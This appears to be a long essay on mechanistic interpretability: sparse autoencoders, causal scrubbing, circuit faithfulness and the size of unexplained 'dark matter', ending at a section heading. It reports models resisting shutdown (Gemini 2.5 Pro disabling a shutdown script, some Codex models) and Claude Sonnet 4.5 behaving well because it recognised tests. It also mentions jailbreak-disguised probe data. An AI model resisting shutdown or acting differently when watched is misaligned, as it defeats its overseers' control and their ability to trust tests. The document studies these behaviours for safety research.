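Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts relate, which lets a person predict what it will do. People don't need to store separately what they can predict, so understanding leads to compression but is not the same thing. In their view, human understanding is especially simple because people have to demonstrate it to others and pass it on. If that is right, the paragraph limit comes from the needs of human readers. A longer account might still serve an auditor with software to search it, although people would then have to trust the software.

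Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite more than a decade of disappointing results. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, DeepMind researchers took months to find components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In BERT, another language model, researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, much as psychologists study behaviour without tracking each brain cell.

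Past failures are evidence that the problem is hard, but they don't establish that it is impossible. Cammarata's audits came later and used AI tools to describe neurons, so the months of labour spent on Chinchilla are a weaker objection than they were in 2025. The BERT result is still a good reason to test every description on texts other than those used to write it.

### One behaviour, many arrangements

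Another argument against complete accounts applies even to simple behaviours. It borrows the idea of multiple realizability from philosophers of mind, who have argued that very different physical systems could all feel pain, so describing one such system doesn't describe pain itself. Similarly, a network may be able to produce one behaviour through many internal arrangements. A researcher who traces one of them has explained that arrangement, but the network might produce the same behaviour in another way on the next input, or after someone disables the part the researcher found. Self-repair is one sign that networks have this flexibility.

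One account can cover several arrangements if they share an algorithm. In the earlier example, a network added three numbers and stored the sum of the first two in neuron L3. Suppose a second network stores that sum in L1, and a third spreads it across all three neurons. All three networks use the same algorithm, so one account covers them, with a different alignment map for each.

Other arrangements share much less. Suppose a network takes two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and has to output 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. It could compute either of these:

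a + b − 2ab  or  (a − b)²

Both formulas give the correct output for all four possible inputs, but one computes the product ab and the other computes the difference a − b. The description "outputs 1 when the inputs differ" fits both, but it only restates the behaviour. An account of the mechanism has to list both methods and specify when the network uses each.

Such a list is a good account if it is short, so multiple realizability would be no more than an inconvenience to researchers if each behaviour had two or three methods. If there were thousands of unrelated methods, the list could become as long as the network, and the objection would amount to the argument from compression again. Researchers would also need to know when the list was complete, and ordinary experiments may never reveal a method that a network uses only in rare conditions.

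The objection is weaker against an account of one network. Many different sets of weights could produce a given behaviour, but a trained network has only one set, and its account has to cover only the arrangements those weights make possible. Further training changes the weights, so researchers would have to recheck the account.

Potts has questioned how well people can evaluate neuron descriptions, but he is more optimistic about the field as a whole. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) disputes the claim that useful explanations of complex networks are impossible. Potts points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying. He accepts that current approaches may not be good enough and treats this as a reason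 to look for better ones.

The comparison with biology is a good reply to the claim that the whole field is futile, but it gives less support to the goal of a complete account. Biologists have learned to treat many diseases without a complete account of a single human cell, so their success could equally support the view that partial understanding is enough.

### The pragmatic alternative

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In July 2025, Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he no longer expected researchers to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before companies deployed very powerful ones. That December, his team described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now works directly on problems that it thinks people must solve for advanced AI to go well, and judges its methods by how much they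 help solve them.

Its main example is a safety test that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. In Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same month, he describes how Anthropic's researchers responded. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one about talking to a real user, then took the difference between the two:

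v = h(test) − h(real user)

This difference is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Subtracting this vector during the safety tests raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8 percent. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model. SAEs, on which the field had spent years, did no better than a vector from one pair of prompts.

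Google DeepMind also gives several reasons to think that complete reverse-engineering is still far off. Features may be in superposition across several layers. Current systems write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms much more complicated. SAEs and similar tools leave reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing, and nobody has found a way to make inherently interpretable networks efficient enough to compete with the best models.

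The DeepMind team suspects that a network contains some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance. Past successes came from studying the legible part. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a similar long tail but draw a different conclusion. The DeepMind team wants to find out how much researchers can do with the legible part alone, and does not claim that the rest is beyond explanation. It calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment.

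The team recommends checking the work against proxy tasks, which researchers can measure on current models and which should indicate progress towards a more distant goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, for example, researchers might train a hidden aim into a current model and see whether others who don't know what it is can discover it. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first and turning to complicated ones only when those fail.

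Simple methods are sometimes enough. In one experiment, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not need to look at its activations. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

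### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

The DeepMind team changed direction partly because of its experience with SAEs, which it had spent much of 2024 working on. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs could beat a simpler method at the practical task of detecting when someone was asking a chatbot for help with something harmful.

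The simpler method was a linear probe, a classifier that calculates a weighted sum of a model's activations:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The SAE probe worked the same way but used a small number k of the SAE's features instead of all the activations. The researchers expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a linear probe can pick up on accidental quirks in its training data, such as a difference in punctuation, and a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less chance to do so.

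The researchers trained the probes on activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 model, using 4,046 harmful and harmless requests. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the training set.

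The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used only one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what they had predicted. Giving the SAEs extra training on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

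In another experiment, the researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The table shows how far these probes fell short.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With extra chat training | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The original SAE's shortfall was about 27 times larger on unfamiliar prompts than on new prompts of the familiar kind. Its reconstruction had lost information that hardly mattered on ordinary inputs but mattered much more on unusual ones. An SAE can therefore look almost complete on a standard test set while missing information that a safety monitor would need.

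Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a write-up by the same researchers, warns that a lower reconstruction error may not make an SAE more useful in practice. It also describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked harder for a strong alternative.

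The DeepMind researchers did find SAEs useful for exploring data. One SAE feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts actually detected question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected the dataset, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Nanda concludes more generally that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know what they are looking for.

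How much these results reveal about complete accounts is open to dispute. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argues that a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, might still have lost to the linear probe. He thinks the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they use only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. The dataset's labels might also reflect a slightly different concept of "harmful intent" from the one the model uses. An SAE that accurately captured the model's concept would then score worse because of that difference. Smith and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the SAEs were poor or harmful intent is not a combination of a few features. The information lost in the reconstructions is better evidence of incompleteness, because it doesn't depend on how many features the probe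 used.

### Relevant details and all details

The pragmatic approach gives up on completeness, but the philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan defend a more modest version of completeness, in which a mechanistic explanation needs only the details relevant to what it explains. They were replying to critics who took philosophers like them to believe that more detail always improves a mechanistic explanation, so that a complete one would describe everything about the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* records Craver's denial that he thinks more details are always better. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists leave out details for good practical reasons.

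On this view, an explanation answers why one thing happened rather than another. The IOI study fits this view because its logit difference compares the right name with the wrong one. A complete answer to "why Mary rather than John?" must include whatever favours one name over the other. It can leave out whatever makes the model produce a name rather than a word like "it", even though the model needs both to finish the sentence correctly.

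A complete account of a narrow question is shorter, but it must still include the messy rules that affect the answer. If mentioning a necklace in the sentence makes the model less likely to choose "Mary" over "John", the necklace is relevant, even if including it makes the explanation untidy. Craver and Kaplan would include it, but the DeepMind team would be willing to leave it out if the account was already good enough for its purpose.

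Philosophers still disagree about how to decide which details are relevant to a contrast. Researchers studying neural networks usually decide by intervening on a component and seeing whether the output changes, so any flaw in their interventions also affects their judgement of what a complete account must contain.

### What success on a proxy task measures

Some critics of the pragmatic approach think it confuses improving a practical score with learning how a model works. A method can do either without the other. If researchers compare everything with the simplest method that raises the score, they will tend to drop work that produced only understanding. Interpretability methods also start at a disadvantage, because studying a model's internals usually takes more work than changing its prompt.

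The Claude test illustrates the difference. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the steering vector, the model's misbehaviour score rose from 0 to about 8 percent. The model may have stopped recognising the test and behaved as it would have with real users. Or the vector may have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it directly caused the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind raises this second possibility but doubts that it happened here. Either explanation fits the score, so researchers have to know something about what the vector does to tell which is right.

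The DeepMind team replies that researchers can design proxy tasks that require understanding. For instance, they can predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, or what removing a given direction from the activations will do, and then check. This is a much better test than a general performance score, although a correct prediction can still rest on a wrong explanation. In the hidden-aim exercise, researchers had access to the training data, and some of their solutions amounted to searching it for suspicious documents, which revealed the aim but not how the model represented it.

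Researchers may also get better at the proxy than at the real task. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the DeepMind essay, identifies this as the essay's main weakness. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score in testing and still fail against a model that hides its intentions. The team therefore advises researchers to keep checking whether a proxy still tracks the goal, and to replace it when it doesn't.

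Others object that practical tasks are a poor guide to basic science. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen made lenses for spectacles. Galileo used Venetian glass to build telescopes. Pointing one at the sky had no practical purpose, but what he saw changed people's understanding of the universe. Bau thinks neural networks offer a similar opportunity to learn what thinking is. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes that too many already do. It suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for an objective test of the findings. Two weeks is short for a project like Gao's, where a useful test might come only after years of work.

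Marks makes a practical argument against waiting for a complete account. He expects that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough and partial understanding should be useful already, and he doubts that a complete and exact account would add much more. That seems right only for some purposes.

### When an account has to be complete

Researchers can show that a model has a hidden aim without explaining most of the network, provided they have good evidence for the part they have found. The same is true when they want to explain a single incident, as with the Gemini shutdown, or block a behaviour they already know about. They can measure how often a detector fails and decide whether that rate is acceptable. Potts notes that OpenAI discovered and fixed GPT-4o's extreme flattery in 2025 without, as far as the public knows, explaining the circuits responsible.

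But researchers can't show that a model will never deceive its users just by finding no deception in the part they understand. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that people shouldn't expect certainty from any area of AI safety, but that a moderately reliable way to find deceptive models would still be extremely helpful. Wiblin then suggested that certainty is out of reach because, even if people understood 90 or 99 percent of a model, the deception could be in the rest.

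A calculation shows when a moderately reliable search is helpful. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that a model contains a deceptive mechanism, and their methods would find 90 percent of such mechanisms without ever raising a false alarm. If they search and find nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1 percent

That large improvement depends on deception being no harder to find than anything else in the network. If deceptive mechanisms tend to lie in the parts that people understand least, a search might find only 20 percent of them even when people understand 90 percent of the network. Finding nothing would then lower the chance of deception only from 10 percent to about 8.2 percent.

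Even guaranteeing that a model will never do something would not always require a complete explanation of the model. Suppose a model takes a dangerous action only when an internal score rises above 0. If the parts that researchers understand never contribute more than −5, and the remaining parts can never add more than 3, the score can't exceed −2. The researchers can rule the action out without knowing what the remaining parts do. The DeepMind team says it is comfortable with methods that ignore the messy part of a network or bound it, but only a bound could support a guarantee. The bound would have to hold for every input, including the unfamiliar ones on which the SAE reconstructions did worst.

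## How much behaviour current accounts leave unexplained

To bound the unexplained part of a network, or safely ignore it, researchers need some idea of its size. They have measured it by running circuits alone, swapping activations that an account treats as equivalent, comparing true activations with reconstructed ones, and tracing how much influence passes through parts that nobody can describe. These methods produce similar-looking percentages, but each measures a different quantity.

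### The indirect-object circuit

The 87 percent figure for the IOI circuit compares the circuit's average performance with the full network's, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-2 small contains heads that attend to the correct name and lower its score. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads reduce the model's loss when it is wrong by making it less confident. A circuit that leaves out some of these heads and some that raise the correct name's score can still come close to the network's average.

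Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit without the opposing heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the network's 3.56, which makes it about 97 percent faithful. The full circuit missed by 0.46, so it would rank lower on faithfulness alone, even though it explained more of the mechanism.

The completeness test showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or all the heads with one job, from both the circuit and the network, the network kept working much better than the circuit did. This is partly because backup heads take over when other heads are removed. Removing every head that normally copies the name to the output reduced the network's logit difference by only 5 percent.

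The full circuit passed those tests but failed when the researchers searched for the worst case. The sets of heads that produced the largest gaps included heads with several different jobs, and the researchers could not say what the heads in a set had in common. The smaller circuit did about as badly in the same search. The extra heads had therefore fixed only the failures that the researchers thought to look for.

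The account still led to a new prediction. If the model finds the right name by detecting which name occurs twice, then repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did not have this effect. However, some heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that never arises in the original sentences and that the account does not cover.

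### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Redwood Research, the organisation behind the IOI study, describes a way to test both which parts of a network matter and what each part does. The researcher writes the account as a small diagram of calculations and specifies which part of the network performs each one. If the account is right, a part's activation on one input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input that is equivalent under the account. Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps at once and checks whether the network still works.

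Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the account, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their answers, and part C does nothing useful.

1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The right answer is yes.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. The account says that D represents "either number is greater than 3", so pick another input for which that is true, such as (8, 0, 4).
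3. Move back to the parts that feed D. On (8, 0, 4), A should find a number greater than 3 and B should not. Pick a separate input that agrees with each of these findings, such as (9, 2, 1) for A and (1, 3, 6) for B. For C, pick any input at all.
4. Move back to the numbers themselves. The account says that A reads only the first number, so keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from a random input. Treat B in the same way, keeping the 3.
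5. Run D on this patchwork and score its answer against the right answer for (5, 6, 7). Repeat the process many times and average the loss.

Here A's output still indicates a number greater than 3, so D should still output yes. If C affected the answer, or if A also depended on the third number, some swaps would make the answer wrong and the loss would rise.

Redwood Research turns the result into a score called loss recovered:

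(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched network and L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps. L_random is its loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, so that its outputs are unrelated to the answers they are scored against.

One of the first test cases was a small transformer that decides whether the parentheses in a string balance. Its own loss was 0.0003, and shuffling the answers raised that to 4.30. Under the most detailed account, the scrubbed loss was 1.22, so the account recovered

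(4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) ≈ 72 percent

Two less detailed versions of the account recovered 84 and 88 percent. A more detailed account permits more swaps, so there are more chances for it to be wrong.

The 72 percent isn't the share of the mechanism that the researchers understood. Balanced strings made up 26 percent of the data, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26 percent chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57 and recover 87 percent on the same scale. The account isn't worthless despite its lower score, because the network is so confident that each error after scrubbing adds a lot to the loss, while a model that always answers 26 percent never makes such confident errors.

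The other test case was induction, by which language models continue repeated text. After "Mr. Dursley" has appeared, a model that reaches "Mrs. Durs" can find the earlier "Durs" and predict "ley", the fragment that followed it. Earlier research had explained this with two kinds of attention head. One marks each position with the word fragment before it. The other, called an induction head, finds the position whose mark matches the current fragment and copies the fragment at that position as the prediction.

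*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the companion post on this experiment, tested the standard account of these heads in a two-layer model, using text where induction often helps. The model's loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads received their activations from unrelated text. The standard account recovered 35 percent of the difference. When its claims were tested separately, the one about what the heads copy recovered 90 percent, the one about their keys (how earlier positions are represented for matching) 79 percent, and the one about their queries (what is matched against those keys) only 51 percent.

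The researchers improved the account by letting the heads match three fragments in a row instead of one, and by including other first-layer heads that add information about the current fragment. The revised account recovered 86 percent of the loss. A looser version, which left several first-layer heads untouched, recovered 91 percent, but the researchers preferred the one that made more specific claims. A researcher can nearly always raise the score by claiming less, so a figure for loss recovered means little unless the reader also knows what the account claims.

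The score can also be too high. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. An account may also omit components that suppress a mechanism, like the opposing heads in the IOI circuit. Scrubbing then scrambles their output, which removes the suppression, and the extra performance hides other gaps in the account. The researchers suggest letting an adversary add detail to an account in whatever way changes the score most.

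Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the IOI study and causal scrubbing, wrote a few months later that he had mistakenly thought he understood loss recovered: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He later said that the results had helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability, and that he believed nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. Another researcher replied that published accounts of small networks trained on modular arithmetic did quite well under the same kind of test. Both can be right, since language models perform many more tasks than those networks, which perform only one.

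### What sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

IOI and induction are single behaviours. SAEs offer a broader measurement, because researchers can compare true and rebuilt activations on any text. The usual figure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − SAE(x)‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is the true activation, SAE(x) is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0.25 means the SAE's squared error is a quarter of what always guessing the average would give.

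Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what happens to this error as SAEs grow. They used published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. For the middle of the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, the FVU of an SAE with d features closely followed

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

The formula gives about 0.31 for 16,384 features, 0.25 for 131,072 and 0.22 for about a million. Reaching 0.20 would take about 16 million features, and no number of features would get below 0.186. That floor is an extrapolation, and it applies to this kind of SAE with about 60 features active at a time. Leo Gao and colleagues earlier found that SAE error on other models also fitted a falling curve plus a constant.

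To learn what the error consists of, Engels and colleagues split it in two:

x − SAE(x) = Bx + r(x)

B is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation, so Bx is the linearly predictable part. The rest, r(x), is called nonlinear error. If an SAE always rebuilds the direction for "blue" at 80 percent of its strength, the missing 20 percent goes into Bx, as does a direction that the SAE never learned. But if the SAE loses "blue" only when "round" is absent, no fixed matrix can predict the loss exactly, so some of the error ends up in r(x).

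Across the SAEs they tested, the linear prediction explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, and less for larger SAEs. In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same number of active features had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little. For the SAE with 16,384 features, the two parts were about equal. If half of its 0.31 error is nonlinear and stays fixed as SAEs get wider, nonlinear error would make up about 70 percent of the smaller error left by a million-feature SAE.

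Larger SAEs also fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict how badly a large SAE would reconstruct the model's activations on each token by multiplying a small SAE's error on that token by a constant. If a small SAE does badly on a particular text, one ten times larger may still do badly on it, even if the average error falls.

### Why a small error can matter

FVU measures how much of the activations' variance an SAE fails to reconstruct, which can differ greatly from how much of the network's behaviour it fails to preserve. Suppose an activation has two parts, one with a variance of 99 and one with a variance of 1, and the network's answer depends only on the smaller part. An SAE that reconstructs the larger part perfectly and loses the smaller one has an FVU of 1 percent, but it loses all the information that determines the answer. An SAE that does the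 reverse has an FVU of 99 percent but preserves the answer.

Real networks show the same effect to a lesser degree. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, describes a case in which the direction with the most variance at one site in a network had almost no effect on the output after the first position in the text. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output used two.

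A 2026 report by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, which the survey also describes, gives results at the other extreme. For every word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the model's activations that made it more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They then separated out the part of a concept's activations that 16 of these directions could best express. That part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it for the matching part of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. Swapping everything else did so in 5 percent. The models were proprietary, the survey found no independent replication, and the choice of 16 was somewhat arbitrary, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

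The increase in loss measures the effect of an SAE's error more directly. Engels and colleagues ran the network on the SAE's output, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error to see how much of the increase disappeared. Each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size. On ordinary text, then, the size of each part is a fair guide to its average effect on loss, and both parts contribute to the network's performance.

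An earlier experiment by Gurnee suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful, because they raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later work, summarised by Engels and colleagues, found that this difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. Changes in arbitrary directions appear to affect networks less than changes that resemble real differences between inputs. SAE errors resemble these real differences, which is a reason to expect even small errors to affect behaviour.

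Averages also hide what happens on particular inputs, as the Google DeepMind experiments with unfamiliar prompts showed. Chess provides another check, because the state of the board is known at every move. According to Shi and colleagues, the best SAEs trained on a chess-playing transformer scored 0.85 on board reconstruction, while linear probes on the original activations scored 0.98. The network held information about the board that the SAE features did not make available in this test.

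### Error nodes and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one site. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers have to connect features across sites, and each SAE's errors carry over into the combined explanation. Sam Marks and colleagues developed an approach called sparse feature circuits, which treats each SAE feature as a node in a causal graph and adds an error node at each site for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. At each site, the features and the error node together add up to exactly the original network's activations. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the circuit, so its interpretable features could not carry out the behaviour on their own.

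Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, take the idea further. They rely on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of many later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model whose steps consist of readable features. This model can give a different output from the original, so for each prompt researchers add error nodes that make up the difference at each layer. They then draw a graph of which features and error nodes influenced which others. An error node shows that the features missed something and how much it influenced the output, but not what it was.

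Anthropic scored the graphs for an 18-layer model by tracing every path from the input words to the output and weighting each by its strength. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 37 percent of the weighted influence travelled along paths that avoided error nodes. With a cross-layer transcoder of the same total size, 10 million features, the figure was 61 percent, and the remaining 39 percent passed through at least one error node.

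Most of this improvement probably came from shorter paths. A second score, for how much of the influence on each node comes from readable sources, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, while the average path shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If each step independently had that chance of avoiding an error node, the share of clean paths would be

0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60

which is close to the reported 0.37 and 0.61. With paths still 3.7 steps long, a rise to 0.80 would have lifted the share only to 0.44. A shorter path can be a real gain, if the old tool drew several nodes where the network takes one step. But the same arithmetic shows how quickly small errors add up. In a graph with paths of 10 steps, 80 percent at each step would leave only 11 percent of paths clean.

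In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said this figure was their own judgement and was hard to measure precisely.

### Four figures for dark matter

Researchers often call whatever their tools leave unexplained "dark matter". Shi and colleagues collected the published figures for it and warned against treating them as estimates of the same quantity.

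| Model and tool | What the figure counts | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs of three sizes | Variance of activations in a middle layer | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAEs of growing size | Variance of activations in layer 20, extrapolated to unlimited size | 18.6% |
| 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder | Weighted influence on the output that passes through an error node | 39% |
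| Claude 3.5 Haiku, attribution graphs | Prompts without a satisfying explanation | About 75% |

The table's figures for Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku measure different things, so they don't show that researchers understand Gemma 2 three times as well. The Gemma figure could fall because the SAE learned to rebuild a direction that the network hardly uses, which wouldn't make any behaviour easier to explain. A researcher can be satisfied with a graph in which 39 percent of the influence passes through error nodes, because the readable 61 percent contains the steps they were asking about, but the graph can still be wrong. The Haiku figure also depends on which prompts people tried and how easily they were satisfied, so another group could get a different number from the same graphs.

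Only the Gemma row comes from peer-reviewed work. The others come from company reports on models whose weights outsiders can't inspect. To compare two tools fairly, researchers would run both on the same model and prompts, and report the variance each leaves unexplained, the loss each adds and the share of influence each can't trace.

### What the remainder could be made of

In the dispute over complete accounts, the causes of the remainder matter more than its size. If it consists of ordinary features that SAEs have not learned yet, larger SAEs should shrink it. Cammarata and Gao would hope for the same from better tools in general. Researchers will need a different kind of account if the remainder consists of something that no list of features can express. The main proposed explanations for the remainder lead to different predictions.

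| Explanation | What should shrink the error | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rare features | A larger SAE, or more training text that contains the rare concepts | A better way of choosing among the features the SAE already has |
| Curved representations | Groups of features that together describe a surface or curve | More training text of the same kind |
| Dense components | More features active at once, or a separate channel that need not be sparse | A larger SAE with the same number active |
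| Fitting error | Better training or encoding for an SAE of the same size | A new kind of feature |
| Noise without structure | Nothing that yields readable features | Replacing the error with another input's error, which should leave behaviour unchanged |

Missing features almost certainly account for some of the error. The linear error shrinks as SAEs grow, and extra training on chat conversations helped in the Google DeepMind experiments. SAEs are especially likely to miss rare features. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Two standard SAE designs, with room for all 3,200, explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common.

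The nonlinear error looks less like a collection of missing features than the linear error does. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each kind of error from the same original SAE. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points harder to interpret. Those differences are modest, but a separate test supports the same conclusion. If an activation is a sum of perpendicular features, each either off or on with a strength of 1, then its squared length equals the number of features that are on, and a linear formula can calculate that number from the activation. A linear formula predicted squared length almost perfectly for the original activations, and noticeably less well for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

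Curved representations are a second possibility. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, so that Sunday lies next to both Saturday and Monday. Representing a circle takes two directions, such as north and east on a map. Researchers have also found a model that tracks how many characters it has written in a line as a position along a curve in its activations. An SAE tends to split such a shape into many features, each covering a short stretch, so a reader who looks at them one at a time may miss the curve.

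But a curve alone doesn't produce an error that no SAE can remove. Suppose an SAE covers a circle with n evenly spaced directions and can use only the one nearest to each activation. The worst squared error, as a share of the activation's squared length, is sin²(π/n), which is about 15 percent for 8 directions, 4 percent for 16 and 1 percent for 32. A larger SAE should therefore do better, unless its new features represent something else. A 2026 study of five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B found that their performance levelled off only at far more features than each curved shape has dimensions. Curves can therefore more easily explain why an SAE's description is long and fragmented than why it has a constant error.

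Dense components fit the constant error better. A dense component uses many directions at once on nearly every input, so an SAE limited to about 60 active features can't express it, however many features it has in total. This matches Engels and colleagues' finding that nonlinear error stayed about constant as SAEs grew but fell when more features could be active. Gao and colleagues had already found that extra features barely helped SAEs trained on random numbers with no sparse structure. With d features, the error fell in proportion to about d^(−0.04), compared with d^(−0.26) on activations from GPT-2 small. Multiplying the number of features by 100 would therefore cut the error by about 17 percent on the random numbers and about 70 percent on the GPT-2 small activations.

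Some of the error may come from flaws in the SAE itself. In the Gemma SAEs, rebuilt activations were about 10 percent too short, and some SAEs contain features that never activate. Engels and colleagues tested whether poor selection of features was a cause by keeping each SAE's features but using a slower, more careful method to choose which ones to activate. Total error fell by 3 to 5 percent and nonlinear error hardly changed, so poor selection is a minor cause. The features themselves could still point in the wrong directions, since the experiment did not change them.

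The remaining possibility is noise. A network's activations follow exactly from its input, so noise here means variation that carries nothing the network uses, such as slight interference between features in superposition. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proposes explaining the readable features, treating the interference as an error term, and taking that term from another randomly chosen input during the test. This is legitimate only if the error has no structure. If some other part of the network compensates for the interference, the account has to include that compensation too.

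At least some of the nonlinear error has structure, because the SAE outputs of earlier components predicted between 4 and 14 percent of it. The loss experiment is harder to interpret. Adding the nonlinear error back improved the network's predictions, which suggests that the network uses the error's content, but the improvement could also occur because later layers depend on a certain amount of variation, whatever its content. Researchers could test this with a causal-scrubbing swap, giving the network the SAE's output plus the nonlinear error from an unrelated input and comparing the loss with the loss under the correct error. If the loss were the same, an account of behaviour on that text could treat the nonlinear error as noise. If it were higher, the error would contain information about the input that the network uses and the account lacks.

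## Whether interventions reveal what the undisturbed network does

Most evidence about circuits comes from interventions, but an intervention changes the network whose output researchers measure. Later components receive inputs they would not otherwise receive, and their response can hide a component's role or make it appear to have a role it never had.

### Self-repair

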